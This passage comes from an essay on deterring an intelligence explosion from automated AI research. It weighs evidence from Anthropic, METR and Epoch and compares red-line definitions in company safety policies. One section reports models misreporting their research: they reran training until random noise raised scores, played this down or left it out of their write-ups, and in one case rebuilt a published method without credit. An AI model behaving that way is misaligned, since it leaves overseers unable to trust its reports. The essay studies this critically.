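Estimates of past progress give this objection some support, since algorithms for the main stage of training seem to have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely, but that the same studies ignored this dependence on scale.

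More chips would loosen the limit, and better AI helps pay for them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this by letting research in one field help research in others, and letting economic growth pay for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy will grow infinitely fast, but the simulation shows that computing power need not be a permanent limit. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent explosive growth either, provided automation of the other tasks advances fast enough.

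The computing objection therefore seems stronger against an explosion within months, on the chips a company already has, than against a large acceleration over several years. Companies cannot build chip factories and power stations as quickly as they can improve software, and a rival would have a better chance of seeing them.

### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI development already is to self-sustaining acceleration, their term for AI continuing to speed up its own progress even if a company adds no people or chips. In their models, this can begin while people still do some of the research. It also may not happen even when AI does all of it, so Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong.

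Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the rough figures they have, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

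4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 percent a point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

Fourfold is probably an overestimate, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent points are probably worth more than early ones. The value of a point could therefore pass 15 percent while the average was still below it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a note on the possible bottlenecks by two of its employees who also co-wrote the paper. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

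Progress may also accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to help much more with some parts of research than with others, producing "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half. Further improvement to that process then saves almost nothing, which is Amdahl's law applied to computing costs. Some improvements also have a low limit. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, no programmer can more than double its speed.

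AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where it can quickly check whether a change worked, without becoming much better at work that is harder to judge. Progress inside the laboratory would then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. That should not reassure a foreign government much, because AI can also practise hacking with quick feedback.

### What a waiting rival would see

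If the last research tasks are hard to automate or chips are scarce, there will be no sudden jump. Research will get faster over years, perhaps with a few spurts, and a rival that holds off until it sees a jump will wait indefinitely. Waiting may not hurt the rival much, because it has time to follow. The greater danger is that it mistakes a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion and attacks a project that was about to stall.

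If the last tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, the pace of research rises sharply even without an intelligence explosion. A rival would then face the kind of large gain in power that makes a threat of sabotage credible, and would have some warning of it. In the example where AI takes over ten more percentage points of the work each year, research is already five times as fast two years before full automation. Ord stresses that a tenfold speedup would be dangerous even without an explosion.

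An explosion would give rivals the least usable warning. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, progress becomes three times as fast as today about twelve and a half months after full automation, and over ten times as fast less than five months later. A rival that waited for the threefold pace and then needed six months to organise sabotage would be too late to prevent the tenfold pace. It would do much better to respond to full automation, which is an argument for the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

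The timetable may even be too long. It starts from today's pace and leaves out any speedup from replacing every researcher with a faster machine. If research were already five times as fast when the doublings began, all nine would take about three and a half months.

The pace of progress is an unreliable sign of whether AI self-improvement is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and below 1 its effects die away. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1 because the laboratory is very productive. A rival that reacts to speed could therefore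 attack a project whose improvements are not compounding and overlook a slower one whose improvements are.

Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about how the feedback behaves, no measurement over a limited period, however precise, can confirm or rule out an explosion, because later rounds of feedback may behave differently. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved along a fairly straight line in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Two intelligence agencies could therefore plot the progress of the same models and disagree about whether it was accelerating.

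A government that wanted early warning would have to look beyond the pace of progress and track how much of the research AI does and how much each new model adds to it. AI companies hold most of those figures internally.

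## How far the automation of AI research has come

AI companies have begun to publish some of those internal figures, and outside researchers have tested models on research tasks. The results show roughly how much of the work people still do, and give some evidence on whether AI is taking it over gradually or in steps large enough for a rival to react to.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's stock-market filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

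Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Growth was gradual up to the summer. The increase from eight to 45 in one quarter looks more sudden, although the filing may count code differently from the June article.

Anthropic admits that lines of code overstate productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but the company would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it did not save four years of work.

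A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that if engineers spend half their time on code and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers have changed what they work on, as well as working faster. Engineers also face a new limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

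Surveying staff does not settle how much faster they work. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March 2026 was the median estimate of 130 research employees, and it is probably too high. METR's review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR had tried a better method, a randomised trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, METR had found that the trial was no longer reliable because developers were holding back the tasks they expected AI to speed up, which probably led the trial to understate the gain.

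### Running experiments and choosing them

Claude does best at research when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result is no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in real training. But on this narrow kind of work, Claude went from useful to superhuman in less than a year.

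A harder test used an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

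Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April.

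These figures flatter the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in research, Mythos Preview would win about

(64 + 20) / 2 = 42 percent

of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still informative, since every model faced the same moments, but it shows improvement at correcting mistakes more than at matching a good researcher.

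Anthropic's broadest figure is its September estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Two figures are too few to establish how the share is growing, so any projection depends on the growth pattern assumed. If February's share was 1 percent, the share rose by about four percentage points a month, and at that rate it would pass 90 percent in late 2027. But the ratio of work led by Claude to work led by people rose about 35-fold, from 1:99 to 26:74, and if it kept multiplying at that rate, Claude's share would pass 90 percent in February 2027.

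Such a rating can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose Claude's contribution to every project grew from 40 to 60 percent over six months, and a rater counted a project as led by Claude once Claude did more than half of the work. The share of projects led by Claude would jump from zero to 100 percent, although its contribution to each had grown by only half. A milder version of this may have happened at Anthropic if many projects passed the threshold at about the same time.

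### Whether progress has sped up

More code and faster experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. METR investigated this with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, details of training runs and interviews with staff. Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

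The remaining evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

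Whether this was a one-time jump or a lasting speedup depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with progress at the old rate before and after it. But the unreleased models keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter replotted METR's graph and got a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Mythos also began a new and larger family of models, so part of the jump may have come from size rather than automated research.

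The acceleration in the researchers' own work must be much larger than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power still grows as before, then algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

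0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(research labor × computing power).

Tripling the rate without more computing power therefore takes nine times as much research labor. Cotra's range of assumptions gives four to nine times, but she settles on perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends heavily on assuming that labor and computing power matter equally. The calculation does explain how researchers can feel that AI has transformed their work while the models improve only twice as fast.

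Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for roughly this event. It calls AI-driven progress "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. The company's stock-market filing says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

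### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can be calculated for public models without access to the companies that made them. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success varies with the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

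In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. It also reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the people who tried the same tasks.

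METR's measure shows the clearest trend in the evidence. When METR first published it, steady doubling fitted the results much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months, but small changes in the estimate mean little. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models hadn't changed.

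*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent however one treats uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because people work at very different speeds. If METR's testers were consistently fast or slow by a typical amount, the time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

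The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours could take a much larger improvement, even though a graph of time horizons would show the same tenfold increase.

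METR has also found its measure harder to maintain. Its older tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours, and it costs more to build longer tasks and have people attempt them. The tasks have to be self-contained, with answers a computer can check, so they leave out much of what researchers do.

METR's November update adds some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting point.

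Time horizons on companies' everyday work appear to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent chance of success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from how the companies define a task. But METR expects time horizons to be shorter on real work, because it is messier than METR's tests and models do worse on messy tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

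### Whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can carry out a complete research project. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access. It then compared each model's improvement over the existing technique with that of SDPO, a method published shortly before the test in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

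GPT-5.6 Sol got 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and after Epoch corrected for this and excluded gains from luck, 15 percent remained. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 scored 2 percent, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026), so it found essentially nothing.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check each one, which would use up some of the time the models save.

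Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both thinking of ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

The comparison is demanding because researchers try many training methods and publish the ones that work. Most researchers would also fail to match SDPO in one attempt. The test covers a single method and measures ability at one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year ago would have scored far worse.

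Models also fall short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues held their interviews before most of these results appeared, so the answers record what people close to the work expected. The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The team found candidates through papers and workshops on related subjects and through personal recommendations, so the sample probably contains too many people who already took the idea seriously. Field analysed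 the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers into categories for the main counts.

Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up researchers who still oversaw everything, then handle parts of a project alone while people chose the direction, and finally run whole research cycles. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at AI research. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most often because it would speed up all the other risks.

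Researchers disagreed about how hard the rest of the path to automating AI research would be. Those at the leading companies mostly expected steady improvement to be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, whereas a doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the field.

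Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said that they had seen several years of objections prove wrong, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, and that someone who raised self-improvement might look like a crackpot. The sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Both explanations may be right, in which case a researcher's affiliation is little guide to how well informed they are. A professor from China described scepticism there too, and said Chinese companies mainly wanted to use AI to make money. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with Delaney's account of opinion in China.

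Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. Counted more loosely, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves. The most common reason was that selling the model would help competitors. Many also pointed out that chips serving customers are not available for research. But ten mentioned that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors, which is a reason to release the models. The unreleased models on METR's graph show that Anthropic does keep some of its best models internal, at least for a time.

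They were divided on red lines. Even supporters thought a line might be hard to specify or verify, and that a government might draw it too early or too late. A company researcher thought AI might pass any threshold set now and prove "not that big of a deal". Almost all favored transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

One company researcher suggested a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone for automating AI research, when it was about five doublings away. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is a little more than half a doubling short. The companies still employ their researchers, so either the last half-doubling matters a great deal or the milestone was a poor one.

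### Coding ability and research judgment

Commercial coding ability and the ability to run AI experiments have risen together, as expected given that most AI experiments consist of code. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons resemble the work customers pay for, and the model that made training code 52 times as fast belongs to the same family as the ones Anthropic sells. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

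Todd shows that the combined growth rate of OpenAI and Anthropic can rise without either company growing faster than before. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. A foreign government that tracked one country's AI industry as a whole could similarly mistake a shift in research towards its fastest laboratory for a general speedup.

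Models' judgment has lagged behind. They choose worse next steps than a researcher who is on the right track, design tests that METR's staff do not want, and write up useless methods as discoveries. People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

The first half of this pattern is strong evidence for the view that small steps leave nothing to deter. As Abecassis predicted, a rival could not have objected to models that run experiments without also objecting to the programming products that came with them. No month stood out as the one in which AI-assisted research became something else. The best candidate for a clear step is Mythos Preview, but its hacking ability drew more attention than its use in research.

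The lag in judgment supports the argument of Hendrycks and Khoja. A fleet of today's models with nobody directing it would probably waste much of its computing power on bad ideas and misreport the results. Full automation therefore still looks different from anything a laboratory is known to have, and a rival that has tolerated all the progress so far has not yet tolerated full automation. It may also arrive quickly once judgment improves, because automating the last tasks brings most of the speedup.

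Anthropic offers two reasons to doubt that judgment will remain a barrier. The first is that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The second is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Anthropic benefits if its investors believe this, and Epoch's test counts against the first reason for now. The second reason is harder to dismiss because, if METR is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while people were still choosing the problems.

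Some of the speedup that Hendrycks and Khoja expect from full automation has come before it, which is a problem for drawing the line there. A twofold speedup is still far from the tenfold one in their argument, and it may be all AI can deliver until it can also choose what to work on. But Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. If the pace reached five times the old one while a few hundred people were still in charge, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace, and a rival that planned to object only at full automation would not yet have objected.

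## Whether the line can be written down

A government has to define fully automated AI research before it can threaten to sabotage it. Companies, scientists and campaigners have all tried to write a limit on AI research, and their versions differ mainly in what they measure. A limit can refer to what a model can do, how fast AI is progressing, how much of the research happens without people, or whether a person has approved the research.

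The choice matters, for example, in judging a hypothetical laboratory where AI does 99 percent of the research and a person approves every training run. If the AI works 100 times as fast as people, a 100-day project takes about two days, as in the earlier table, compared with one day under full automation. A rival that fears full automation therefore has nearly as much reason to fear this laboratory.

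Real laboratories are moving in this direction. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI systems running experiments at people's direction. Scribner defines recursive self-improvement as AI building better versions of itself "without human guidance". Neither OpenAI nor the imaginary laboratory meets that definition, however little guidance people give.

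### One laboratory under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to the imaginary laboratory. The wording about approval comes from the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as quoted by Field and colleagues. The other wordings come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

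| What it measures | Operative words | Does it catch the laboratory? | Can a token human role evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | AI should not improve itself "without explicit human approval" | No | Yes |
| Share of work done without people | "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | No | Yes |
| Ability | Models could "fully substitute" for all research staff | Only if AI could also do the last 1 percent | No |
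| Rate of progress | "double the rate of progress" | Yes, if automation has doubled the pace | No |

### Approval and autonomy

The Beijing wording permits the laboratory because a person approves everything. Suppose the 1 percent of the work that people still do consists entirely of approvals. In a 100-day project, that is one eight-hour working day. If the AI proposes 100 runs, the approver has 4.8 minutes for each.

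A stricter rule might require an approver to spend an hour on each run. One approver would then need 12.5 days, and the project would take about 13.5 days instead of two. But by paying 12 more salaries, the laboratory could have 13 approvers do the 100 hours of work in a day, and the project would again take about two days. The rule would slow research for long only if the laboratory could not find enough people who understood the runs.

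The longer form of the Beijing line requires human assistance as well as approval, but if people still do the last 1 percent of the work, that arguably counts as assistance. The word "itself" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. A model that designs a different model has not, strictly speaking, improved itself. The wording can also cover too much. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited compiler optimization, the routine process by which software makes other software run faster, as an example of how hard it is to say what counts.

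An approval rule still has some value because it requires a person who can stop the process and answer for it. That helps with the fear that everyone will lose control of a superintelligence. It does nothing about the fear of domination, since having an American approve every run would not make China any safer from an American superintelligence.

Anthropic uses the phrase "large-scale, fully autonomous research" to help decide which unreleased models its risk reports must cover. Research that needs even one person's approval is not fully autonomous, so it falls outside the phrase. Anthropic's reports must also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, but a treaty that borrowed only the phrase would lack this second test.

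The obvious fix is to lower the figure from 100 percent to, say, 90, which requires deciding how to measure AI's share of the research. In the imaginary laboratory, AI takes 0.99 of a day to do work that would have taken people 99 days, and the approver takes one day. AI's share is 99 percent if measured by the labor it replaces, about half if measured by elapsed time, and zero if measured by final decisions. A company could therefore stay under the limit by choosing either of the last two measures.

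Krystal Jackson's article for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. This framing is sensible because the same model can answer customers' questions in one configuration and train its successor in another. A rule could list what AI may not do alone, such as starting a large training run or choosing its successor's training data. Each item would be clearer than a percentage, but having a person sign off on each one would be enough to satisfy the rule.

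### What a model could do without its supervisors

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met by passing either of two tests. One is whether its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This test concerns what would happen if the staff left, so keeping someone for show doesn't change the result. If the approver in the imaginary laboratory merely signs forms, AI could replace him, and the laboratory meets the test.

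But if the last 1 percent is deciding which problems are worth working on, and AI is bad at that, the laboratory fails the ability test even though it finishes the project in the same two days. Such a laboratory may well appear before one that passes, because AI's judgment has lagged far behind its coding.

The cost condition leaves another gap. If a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that could replace them for $6 billion would not meet the condition. No company would want to pay that much, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might.

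Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a similar test, which is met if AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. This is a lower bar than automating the work of Anthropic's entire research staff if "any team" means that one team is enough, and about the same bar if it means every team. A company can settle the ambiguity by asking its staff what they intended, but two governments would each be inclined to choose the reading that suited them.

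### How fast is too fast

Anthropic's other test, the doubled pace of progress, ignores who does the work, though automation has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Doubling has a particular meaning here. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress makes computing power and algorithms each three times as good, for a ninefold gain. Twice that pace is two such years in one, or

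9 × 9 = 81,

and not 18.

The imaginary laboratory would probably meet this test. It does research about 50 times as fast as before. In the simple model that Cotra used, where discovery depends equally on labor and computing power, 50 times the labor makes algorithms improve √50, or about seven, times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, the total pace becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 7.07 ≈ 4

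times the old one. That is well past Anthropic's line. It would fall short of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, whose most serious level required a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI offered an ability test as an alternative, a superhuman AI research scientist. Two American companies could thus look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

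The great merit of a rate test is that it measures what rivals fear. If AI did 99 percent of the work but no faster than the people it replaced, the test would not register it, and a foreign government could reasonably ignore it too. The test's main defect is that it is late, because the faster pace shows up in models only after the research behind them is finished. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces Anthropic's admissions of this problem through successive versions of its stock-market filing. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

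The test also compares Anthropic with its own past, and rivals care more about how it compares with them. The July 2026 revision makes this plain. It says the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose a worldwide shortage of chips would cut the pace of AI research to 40 percent of what it was, and that automation restores one company to the old pace. By its own history, nothing has changed. A foreign competitor without automation is still at 40 percent, so the company is moving

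1 / 0.4 = 2.5

times as fast as its rival, and its lead is growing. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that such a trend might continue without getting any steeper. This makes sense for a company watching for runaway self-improvement, but a rival government could fall hopelessly behind a steady trend.

### The specification problem

Field and colleagues call the general difficulty the specification problem. A forecaster they interviewed said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Governments fear AI that could overturn the balance of power, but nobody can measure that ability. They can measure scores on a test of AI research and set a threshold, but a harmless model may reach it and a dangerous one may fall short of it. Once reaching the threshold has consequences, developers also have a reason to stay just below it.

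Anthropic's policy shows this drift clearly. Its threshold starts with research that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and names energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI. It then limits the company's tests to AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". The policy also argues, reasonably, that automating AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. But a laboratory that automated weapons design first would worry its rivals more and would not meet the two tests.

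Anthropic has changed the wording repeatedly while trying to make it usable. The table is based on the policy's change log, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | At a lower level, AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research. At a higher one, AI that can dramatically accelerate progress |
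| February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or progress twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much |

February's wording had a baseline that anyone could look up, but it depended on what a single model could do to the pace of a whole field. April's wording compared the pace itself with that of a world in which AI had not helped, which nobody can observe. July's added a comparison with real history, over at least three generations of models, and required that the trend "seems likely" to lead to further acceleration, where April's had required only that it "could". These changes are all reasonable, but according to the change log, the threshold "has proven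 difficult to operationalize". A foreign government that had built its plans on February's line would have had to revise them twice by the middle of July.

In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, accuses the company of removing "key tripwires". The accusation is partly true. Anthropic has dropped the lower threshold it had in March 2025, set at entry-level research, although it writes in its current policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. It has also weakened its commitment about what happens when a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current policy,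 it promises a delay mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong protections of their own.

The promise that applies when Anthropic leads is the most relevant one to a rival government, because the company would be most cautious when its lead was largest, which is when a rival would have most to fear. But Anthropic is free to speed up again once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and it alone judges whether it has one.

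### What happened when a company crossed its own line

The threshold got its first real test in the second half of 2026. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by July 15. The danger is the same at 1.97 as at 2, and the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than the difference. This hardly matters to a company deciding whether to write another report, but a government deciding whether to cut the power to a foreign datacenter would be relying on a difference too small to measure reliably.

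On November 10 Anthropic declared in a revised filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner rightly points out that both can be true, since one judgment concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the whole company.

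Allowing for expectations is a good answer to the problem of lateness, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast, and Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts. The date on which the line was crossed therefore depended as much on the company's confidence as on any event in its laboratory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that by the end of the month the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases does not by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is what a rival would worry about.

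### Inexact standards

Much of this would not trouble Hendrycks and Khoja, who compare deterrence to the legal duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's experience gives them some support. The company began with specific lists of protections for each level of capability and later found them "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, in whatever form suits the case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle, so he pays less attention than usual to its exact wording.

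Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment of risk. It thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate, but rival states have no such body.

Deterrence can tolerate a lot of doubt from the attacker's point of view. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a rival lost 100 units if a superintelligence bid succeeded and 15 if it attacked. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious project really is such a bid, and assume that an attack would end it. The rival does better to attack when

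100*p* > 15,

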